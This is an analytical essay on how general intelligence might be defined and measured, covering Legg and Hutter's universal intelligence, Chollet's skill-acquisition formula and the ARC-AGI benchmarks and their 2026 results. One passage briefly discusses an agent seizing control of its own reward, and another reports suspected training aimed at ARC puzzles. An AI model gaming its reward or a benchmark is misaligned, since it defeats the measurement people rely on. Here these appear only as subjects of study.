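Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to pursue *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun has also said that real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training.

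This is very broad for a proposal to embrace specialisation, since it covers everything people can do and more. It also needs a way to weight tasks, because one system might learn languages faster while another learns surgery faster.

Goldfeder and colleagues require tasks outside the human range to have "utility", in order to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks. They don't define the word, but mention economic value and societal agreement as possible meanings. If utility means economic value, their definition depends on the economy. If it means whatever society agrees is important, the definition is independent of the economy but still depends on human interests. Either way, the first half of the definition depends on human abilities.

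### Is generality relative to a set of tasks?

Majumdar tries to turn these doubts into theorems. In *The Relativity of AGI*, a system is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. It must meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which requires a minimum score on all but a small share of tasks, say 5 per cent, weighted by their probability.

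The main theorem, that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another, is plausible, but its proof has a gap. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task that the system does well with one containing only a task that it does badly. Success at one task doesn't show that the system meets the other conditions, such as that earlier experience helps with new tasks. The gap is easy to repair. If a system meets all nine conditions under some distribution but would fail at some possible task, it no longer has breadth under a distribution that puts all the probability on that task.

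Several of the stronger results don't survive checking:

- Majumdar claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality. The proof only covers changes larger than the permitted 5 per cent. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time still has breadth after any shift of up to 4 percentage points.
- Majumdar claims that a disturbance breaks the robustness condition if it harms any share of the tasks, but the condition allows for some harm. The proof needs 1 to be no greater than 0.95.
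- A bound on transfer implies that when a system's training leaves little trace of the particular tasks it practised on, its practice score is on average close to its score on new tasks. Majumdar draws the opposite conclusion, that the practice score is then unreliable.
- Majumdar claims that no fixed standard for expected performance can hold under every distribution. But a system that scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on three tasks averages at least 0.7 whatever their weights.

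The last of these mistakes shows that a weighting is sometimes unnecessary. A system's worst score is the same however the tasks are weighted, but it still depends on which tasks are in scope. If the scope includes all eight problems with three labels, every fixed rule for predicting the third label has a worst score of zero.

Majumdar also argues that no computer program can correctly decide which systems are AGIs, and therefore that no system can certify itself as one. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which is about what programs do when their running time is unlimited, but Majumdar's systems have a limited budget. If there are three tasks and a system may take at most 1,000 steps on each, an examiner can run it for up to 3,000 steps and work out the score. With infinitely many tasks, an exact answer may be impossible, but proving that would take a different argument.

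Generality is relative to a distribution by definition, whether or not these arguments hold. In the same way, which of two systems has the higher average score can depend on the weights. Some distributions can still be more reasonable than others. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but the ground is a sensible frame for most purposes on Earth.

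## Can simplicity decide how much each task counts?

If the ranking of two minds depends on how much each task counts, a definition independent of human interests needs weights that don't come from people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for such weights in the theory of computation. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a single measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and prediction programs. After reviewing some 70 informal definitions, Legg and Hutter settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

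### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever it interacts with. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is right half the time, and no strategy does better. If they are heavily biased, an agent that notices can do better by changing its guess.

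Legg and Hutter use rewards because many agents can't understand instructions. A trainer can't explain a task to a dog in words, but can give it food when it does the right thing. The agent's only fixed goal is to collect reward, and each environment determines how the agent earns it, such as by winning a game or solving a puzzle.

Adding up rewards forever could give an infinite total. The usual solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay, but then someone has to choose the percentage, which determines how far ahead an agent needs to plan. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. If $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$, the expected total for agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

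$$V_\mu^\pi=\mathbf{E}\left[r_1+r_2+r_3+\cdots\right].$$

The definition covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Environments can involve chance, as coin tosses do, if a computer can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter point out that no law of standard physics breaks this condition, so the definition may well cover every environment an agent could meet in our universe, as well as many it could not.

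### Weighting by program length

There are infinitely many such environments, so their weights must eventually shrink if the total is to be finite. This doesn't determine which environments should have the largest weights. Legg and Hutter give the most weight to simple environments, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but it gives 58 next, which an examiner would mark wrong. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting the simpler pattern.

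They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program can do much better than list them. If $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, its weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. An agent's *universal intelligence* is then

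$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $E$ is the set of all the environments in scope. Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which stops the weights from adding up to more than 1.

Complexity is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that behaves in very intricate ways but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. No environment could be easier, but it has a small weight because even the shortest program that describes it is long.

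### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the measure by ranking some agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess superbly but can't do anything else, and chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment.

A simple learner beats both of them. For each observation, it records the average reward that followed each action. Ninety per cent of the time it chooses the action with the highest average, and otherwise it chooses at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can pick up patterns in a great many environments.

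Better learners score higher still. A learner that remembers the last two rounds can discover that alternating between two buttons earns more. One that also plans two rounds ahead can succeed in a playground slide game, where resting at the bottom earns a little, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns 16 times what resting would earn in that round. Over the whole game, climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting.

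This order is plausible, but the argument for it is informal. In the button game, the available reward halves every round to keep the total below 1, so less than 1 per cent of the total is left after the tenth round. An agent that needs ten rounds to notice the pattern gains almost nothing by noticing it. An agent with a longer memory also has a bigger table to fill, so it may do worse than the simple learner where a short memory is enough.

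AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in earlier work, has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses universal intelligence as a guide and treats AGI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum that ends at AIXI.

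Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing signals from human senses.

Universal intelligence is independent of the economy, since a change in wages would not change the length of any environment's program. Legg and Hutter go further and call it "in no way anthropocentric". They argue that computation isn't the product of any one culture, because every general model of computation that anyone has proposed can compute the same things. This is a good argument about which environments to include. Alien mathematicians would presumably arrive at the same set of computable environments, but they might weight them differently.

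### The reference machine

A program's length depends on its language, so Kolmogorov complexity is relative to a *reference machine*, the universal computer whose language we use to write the programs. Suppose that on machine 1 the shortest program for environment X has 3 bits and the shortest for environment Y has 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. On machine 2, the lengths are swapped. Agent A gets the full reward of 1 in X and nothing in Y, agent B does the reverse, and they do equally well everywhere else.

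| | Weight of X | Weight of Y | A's score from X and Y | B's score from X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1/8 | 1/1024 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Machine 2 | 1/1024 | 1/8 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

A is more intelligent than B according to machine 1, and less intelligent according to machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians who work with Kolmogorov complexity can usually ignore the choice of machine, because any universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translation program. If that program has $c$ bits, switching machines adds at most $c$ bits to the complexity of anything, which hardly matters for a file of a million bits. But $c$ extra bits can divide an environment's weight by $2^c$, which is 128 for the 7 bits in the example and about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits. The effect is most serious for the simplest environments, which have most of the weight.

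Legg and Hutter admitted that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggested limiting the choice to simple machines, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. This is probably right for an agent that does well in nearly every environment, because it would do well under nearly any weights. Limiting the choice to simple machines helps less when comparing agents with different strengths, such as people, bats and chess computers.

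### The search for a natural machine

The problem would go away if one machine were mathematically the natural choice. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller shows why we might want there to be one. Someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program that prints this record almost certainly has about a million bits. Müller defines a second machine that prints the record when its program is "0". When its program begins with "1", it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine can do everything the ordinary one can, but the record is now one of its simplest outputs, because the program that prints it is one bit long.

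The second machine seems unnatural, and Müller tried to express this mathematically. That machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Unnatural machines may generally be hard to imitate, so Müller imagined a random walk in which a machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

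Müller proved that the walk never settles, because it can follow an endless chain of machines, each very likely to imitate the next, without ever coming back. He compares these machines to a computer virus because each one imitates many slightly modified copies of itself. He also argues that any other attempt to choose a machine will leave some ambiguity, because we can always relabel a machine's outputs by a computable rule and get another machine that is just as good a candidate. The walk can settle if we restrict it to a smaller set of machines, but relabelling produces rival sets too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that if some class of machines is especially good for learning, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights.

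Hutter later helped to show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take AIXI for any reference machine and look at its first action, say "left". They then construct an environment in which going left first earns nothing forever, and any other first action earns the maximum forever. Another universal machine can give this environment 99 per cent of the weight and share out the remaining 1 per cent as before. On that machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99.

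The choice of machine can also give almost any behaviour a high score. Leike and Hutter describe a *dogmatic prior*, which puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some machine gives that policy a score as close to the maximum as we like. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

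Leike and Hutter acknowledge that dogmatic machines are unnatural, but such machines needn't be very complicated. To imitate one, an ordinary machine needs little more than a description of itself and of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is a short policy. If the dogmatic machine leaves about a thousandth of the weight on the original environments, it can imitate the ordinary one with about 10 extra bits. A rule that reference machines must be able to imitate each other with short programs might therefore fail to exclude it. Leike and Hutter also point out that such a rule requires a machine for measuring program length, so someone still has to choose a machine.

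Another response is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the normal practice in theoretical work on Kolmogorov complexity. It works well there, but it would leave almost no rankings of agents, since nearly every agent comes out near the top on some machine. (Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent beats another in some environments without losing in others.)

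People could also agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests treating the reference machine for prediction as a "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because it stands out. Conventions work well for units of measurement because choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit never affects which of two cups of tea is hotter. But the choice of reference machine can affect which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, so agreeing on one would settle by convention something we wanted to learn from the measure.

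An arbitrary choice of machine need not make the measure depend on human interests, since people could draw one by lot, but it is hard to see why anyone should care about the resulting ranking. Researchers' reasons for choosing a machine tend to be about what they want agents for. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a machine based on the programming language Lisp would favour environments that lists can describe compactly, while one based on Prolog would favour logical rules. They think a complex machine should resemble the real world, because we want agents that can deal with real problems. A moderately complex one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. This is a sensible way to choose, but it brings a human interest into the weighting.

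### Should simple environments count for more?

Even if everyone agrees on a machine, the weighting may favour simplicity too much. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) doubt that an agent that solves every problem of up to 20 bits, but none beyond that, is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on all problems.

If there were exactly one environment of each length, the formula would give the environments of up to 20 bits $1-2^{-20}$ of the weight, or about 99.9999 per cent. An agent that is perfect in those 20 environments and scores 0 in all the others would get 0.999999 overall, beating an agent that gets 0.9 in every environment. Twenty bits is less than the 24 that a computer normally uses to store the word "cat".

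Real languages have many more long programs than short ones, so the imbalance is less extreme in practice. In the language that Legg and Veness used, programs of 20 symbols or more carried a significant share of the weight, and many environments with programs of about 30 symbols already seemed incomprehensible to them. The reference machine therefore also affects how far simple environments dominate the score.

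Dropping the preference for simplicity could leave nothing to measure. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless we constrain the reference machine. He then adapted it to machines with finitely many states and proved a No Free Lunch result for that version, which led him to propose a less abstract measure. Some preference among environments seems unavoidable, but Hibbard's result doesn't show that it must be for simple ones.

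In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to the appeal to Occam's razor itself. They find "simplicity" vague, suspect that people interpret it very differently, and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also argue that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where elementary particles make up planets and galaxies, and organic molecules make up cells and mammals.

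The complaint about vagueness is unfair to Legg and Hutter, who define simplicity precisely once they have a reference machine. The argument about galaxies isn't very strong either, because a short program can produce very complicated results, and simple physical laws may have produced the galaxies. But the objection about foundations is serious. The success of physics is some evidence that our universe has a short description, but not that an environment with a 3-bit program should count 128 times as much as one with a 10-bit program.

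Legg and Hutter could reply that they are defining what it is to act sensibly without knowing which environments an agent will meet, not predicting those environments. They imagine a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for "yes" and loses it for "no". Unknown to the player, the stranger will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. The intelligent answer to that note is still "yes". A player who has failed to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive, but only by luck.

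This is why a measure should reward good bets as well as good outcomes. But a bet on a simple pattern is good only if simple patterns are common or we have some other reason to trust them. Dominitz and Manski mention one such reason from machine learning theory, which can justify preferring simple hypotheses without assuming that the truth is simple. However, that is advice about how to learn, not about how an examiner should weight the questions.

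### Rewards and willingness

The formula assumes that an agent tries to get reward. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, which they call AIXI's twin sister, that tries to get as little reward as possible. It has the lowest possible score, yet it predicts and plans as well as AIXI, because minimizing reward in every environment is just as hard as maximizing it. An agent that ignored rewards might also get a low score, however cleverly it pursued a goal of its own. Universal intelligence therefore measures ability combined with a willingness to pursue reward.

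Experimenters have the same problem with animals. They use food as a reward because rats want it, but even then they can't easily tell whether a rat is unable to solve a task or hasn't worked out what the task is. Legg and Hutter accept this difficulty as a consequence of using a very general method.

They also accept that an agent's reward may belong inside the agent, as pain does in people. But if the agent had complete control over its own rewards, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that assigns rewards based on the state of the environment. For convenience, they make this system part of the environment. That is harmless in chess, where the rules determine who has won, but less natural for an animal whose goals come from its own body.

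### Unlimited computation

An agent's universal intelligence does not depend on how much computation it uses. An agent could store AIXI's actions for the first part of its life in an enormous table and look them up. Leike and Hutter proved that a large enough table gets as close as we like to AIXI's score, at least if rewards in the distant future count for little. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments.

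Several other researchers make efficiency part of their definitions. Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as making optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This seems right about brain size but less convincing about speed. A person who solves a puzzle in a minute seems cleverer than one who needs a year, but the formula treats them alike because it counts rounds, not minutes. It does reward learning from few observations, which is a different kind of efficiency.

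Hutter had already defined a limited version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*, which restricts the length of the programs it considers and the time they can take in each round. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) combines similar limits in its account of how much work a system needs to reach a goal. Adding limits makes a definition more realistic, but someone has to choose the limits.

### A definition without a test

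Kolmogorov complexity is also incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it correctly for every input, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score from the formula. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition doesn't have to be a test. For example, a random sequence is one with no regularities, but statisticians can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could design an obviously regular sequence that passed them all.

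This is a good reply if the measure can be approximated. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) shows how easily an approximation can lose the original idea. It adopts Legg and Hutter's formula, observes that it is practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each weighted by difficulty. This brings back the ordinary weighted average, in which the mathematics of simplicity determines neither the tasks nor their weights.

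Hernández-Orallo had built a usable test from similar mathematics in the late 1990s. The C-test asks people to continue sequences of letters, such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g, because a, c, e, g alternates with a, z, y, x). It measures a pattern's complexity by the length of a program that generates it plus the logarithm of the program's running time, which makes the complexity computable. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers found that fairly simple programs could also do well, and the sequences don't respond to anything the test taker does.

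Legg and Veness returned to interactive environments, using random programs in BF, a language with only eight commands, as the environments. A random process produces short programs more often than long ones, so sampling gives shorter programs more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would score zero.

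Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, from one that acted at random to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. In games of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order they expected, with MC-AIXI first. But MC-AIXI learned slowly, and it did less well compared with simpler agents in shorter games. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape, which serves as its memory, or the order in which the program printed the observation and the reward.

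This was encouraging, but it was a weak test of the reference-machine problem. All the variants were versions of BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they had only one data point. Most of the agents also formed a series in which each was roughly an improvement on the last. Changing the weights is much more likely to reverse the order of two specialists, such as a navigator and a mathematician, but they tested no such pair.

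### Twenty people and a table of numbers

In the same year, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a machine the same test (*Comparing humans and AI agents*, 2011). Each exercise took place on a network of three to nine cells, which people saw as coloured squares. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the network in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player could see everything but had to work out which character was which. Symbols with no obvious meaning represented the characters, so that people would not have an unfair advantage. A full test had seven exercises and 350 moves, and a player moving at random could expect an average reward of zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

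The human players were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The machine was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action has proved in each situation. It took the same 20 tests as the people.

| | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference between people and Q-learning, a simple algorithm, was not statistically significant. The sample was small, but the published statistics suggest that any true human lead in these exercises would be no more than about 0.05. Both tended to do worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so complexity was some guide to difficulty for each.

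Some of this was due to the design. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had chosen the settings for Q-learning from 400 combinations after trying each in 1,000 sessions. The exercises were unrelated, so people could not build on what they had learned in earlier ones. Good and Evil followed fixed random patterns and never reacted to the player. Legg and Veness suspected that patterns like these suit algorithms better than people. They also objected that the exercises did not come from a universal machine, so the test differed significantly from Legg and Hutter's measure.

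Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, since they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. Someone could instead accept the result, because a measure that is independent of human interests need not rank people highly, and Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would score so highly. But the objection to the test need not come from human vanity. People can learn chess, algebra and foreign languages, and Q-learning's small table of numbers could not. A computer could simulate environments that require all of these skills, so they are within the scope of universal intelligence. The disagreement is over how much weight those environments should have.

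Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the weighting. They argued that a universal distribution gives a high probability to very simple patterns and makes rich interaction impossible, even in some highly complex environments. They recommended giving more weight to environments in which agents accumulate knowledge, deal with other agents and get reactions to what they do. These changes would probably put people ahead, but they would also make the weighting reflect human life more closely.

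## Does measuring learning avoid the choice of tasks?

If people only tie with Q-learning on a test, the test seems not to measure how much more people can learn. One remedy is to measure learning itself. If intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills, perhaps nobody has to decide in advance which skills matter. In 2019, Chollet proposed defining a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far each task goes beyond that experience.

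### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can increase a system's skill with built-in knowledge or extra training data, so skill alone is little evidence of intelligence. He imagines a table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response, and treats any new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited practice data, such a table could play any given video game well, but it would not help with a different game.

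OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. A strong human player can often do well with an unfamiliar character at the first attempt, and Chollet wants a measure that captures this difference.

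### The formula

In Chollet's scheme, a system practises a task and then produces a *skill program*, which is a frozen set of instructions for doing that task. The intelligence belongs to the system that writes the program and not to the program. Chollet measures information as Legg and Hutter do, by the length of the shortest program that produces something. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

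$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right].$$

The terms are as follows:

- $T$ is a task, and Avg takes the average over all the tasks in the scope.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill at which the task counts as solved.
- $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching that level.
- $C$ is a *curriculum*, meaning one possible course of practice. The sum includes only those that bring the system up to the required level, and $p_C$ is the probability of each. A system that gets there half the time therefore earns about half the credit.
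- $P_T$ stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system's initial knowledge already supplies.
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for *experience*, the relevant new information that the system meets in practice, relative to the length of the solution. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up.
- $G_{T,C}$ is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the system's initial knowledge with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

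Suppose that the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and that three systems all learn to solve it every time. If we set $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ to 1, their scores might be:

| | Initial knowledge | Experience | Still missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 bits | 40 bits | 50 bits | 0.5/0.5 = 1.00 |
| System B, which knew more | 40 bits | 40 bits | 20 bits | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
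| System C, which learns more slowly | 10 bits | 80 bits | 50 bits | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 |

A test of skill would give all three the same mark. Chollet's formula puts A first, because it got further from less.

Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive term. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). One of the shortest rules that fit is "true above zero", but this rule fails on a test point at −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have succeeded. Chollet concludes that handling future situations can require keeping information that was not needed for past ones.

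If the shortest rule that fits the practice examples also passes the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 would therefore earn no credit. Yet finding the simplest pattern can be very hard, and Legg and Hutter regard it as central to intelligence.

The formula also has the reference machine problem, in a worse form. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, notes that generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the ratio is 0.01. In another programming language that makes every program a million bits longer, the lengths are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 and the ratio is almost exactly 1, which moves the same task from one end of the scale to the other. Such a language would be perverse, but Müller could not solve the problem of choosing a sensible one in general.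 Gurevich adds that no program can approximate these lengths to within a fixed error, and concludes that Chollet's mathematics is best taken as inspiration.

Chollet also intends the definition to be useful for research, and he does not claim it is the one true definition. When Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, about it, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

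### The value of a task

The term $\omega_T$ matters most for the choice of tasks. It is a weight assigned to each task by a function that Chollet calls the "subjective frame of reference" of the definition. To evaluate human-like intelligence, he would give a high value to tasks relevant to people and a value of zero to tasks irrelevant to human experience, which removes those tasks from the scope.

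As with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the formula can't rank two systems that learn different things quickly until someone decides how much each thing is worth. Basing that decision on wages gives an economic definition of learning ability, but it could equally be based on something non-economic, such as what children enjoy.

The required level of skill is another choice, and Chollet calls it subjective too. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to measuring learning efficiency because people learn at different rates at different stages. One student may learn quickly up to 90 per cent and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast. Suppose the first reaches 90 per cent after 10 hours and 95 per cent after 100, and the second reaches the same levels after 20 and 30 hours. The first is the more efficient learner at a threshold of 90 per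 cent, but the second is more efficient at 95. Fixing a threshold answers Chen's objection, but the ranking then depends on which threshold is chosen.

The formula doesn't measure breadth either. It averages over a system's scope, which Chollet defines as the valued tasks the system is capable of learning. A system that could learn only one valued task, but learned it very efficiently, would therefore have a very high average. To avoid this problem, Chollet allows comparisons only between systems that can learn the same tasks. This rule is sensible, but it means that whoever chooses the shared scope decides how general a system must be before the formula measures how efficiently it learns.

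### Is a human frame of reference necessary?

Chollet accepts that the definition needs a frame of reference and argues, against Legg and Hutter, that an anthropocentric one "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". In his view, intelligence can only be measured over some scope, and the value of one scope relative to another is "entirely subjective". He adds that if a system's abilities had no overlap with ours, we wouldn't be interested in it or even perceive it as intelligent, and that human-relevant tasks are, for now, the only scope we can meaningfully assess.

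The first step doesn't count against Legg and Hutter, because they specify a scope and their difficulty was how to weight it. The claim about what we can assess is too strong. Biologists could test how quickly a bat learns to find food among unfamiliar echoes and score it by the food it catches, although people don't hunt by echolocation. Chollet also mentions that people readily see intelligence in tool use but not in an octopus's camouflage. If we are bad at noticing minds unlike our own, we will keep overlooking them if we use a human frame of reference.

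Chollet's better argument for building tests around people is that we want to compare machines with them. He doesn't deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or be valuable. His conclusion is broader than this argument supports, since it makes tests built around people necessary only for measuring human-like intelligence.

### Innate knowledge and the first ARC tests

A fair comparison also requires the systems to start with similar knowledge. Chollet takes the human starting point from *Core Knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born knowing. According to the theory, people innately expect objects to hold together and not vanish, and expect some objects to be agents with goals. They can also compare and add small numbers and have a basic grasp of geometry, such as whether something is inside or outside a boundary. Chollet notes that other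 animals, particularly primates, have much of this knowledge too, so the starting point is less specifically human than the tasks.

He published the definition with a test based on these assumptions, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and an unstated rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid words, pictures of real objects and learned symbols such as arrows. People wrote most of them by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

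ARC-AGI-1's score is the share of puzzles solved, not the result of Chollet's formula. The benchmark has no numerical estimate of generalisation difficulty, which Chollet lists as one of its weaknesses. Two people who tried the private puzzles got 97 and 98 per cent. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems stayed below 20 per cent until 2024.

Chollet and others then formed the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By the end of that year, they suspected that developers had found a way to gain skill at these puzzles through heavy training too. A company can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. As evidence, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that they gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of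 numbers, without mentioning colours or the name of the test. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. They could not tell whether the training was deliberate or how much it had helped.

### Learning a game without instructions

The Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim of each game. The games rely on the same kinds of innate knowledge as the earlier puzzles. To check that two games were really different, the designers looked at whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

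The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the test, defines the baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score for the level is the baseline divided by the machine's number of actions, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.

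The Foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten solved it completely. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The baseline for each level includes only the people who finished it. If four of the ten finish, the machine has to match the middle result of those four, so the standard is higher than the average person's performance.

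This procedure also limits the test by human ability, because it excludes any game that no person could learn, even if a machine or a bat could learn it quickly. The test is independent of the economy, since a change in wages would not affect the games or scores, but it depends on human interests.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two later models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, and describes how they failed. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, an arcade game it knew from its training data. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, and got stuck on the second level with the same idea.

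| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The July and November figures are from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list doesn't separate the two set-ups for Astra, but its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95 per cent, so the rise since July may be partly due to a change in the software around the models.

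A *harness* is the software that passes information between a test and a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two scores come from setups that differ mainly in how much the model could remember.

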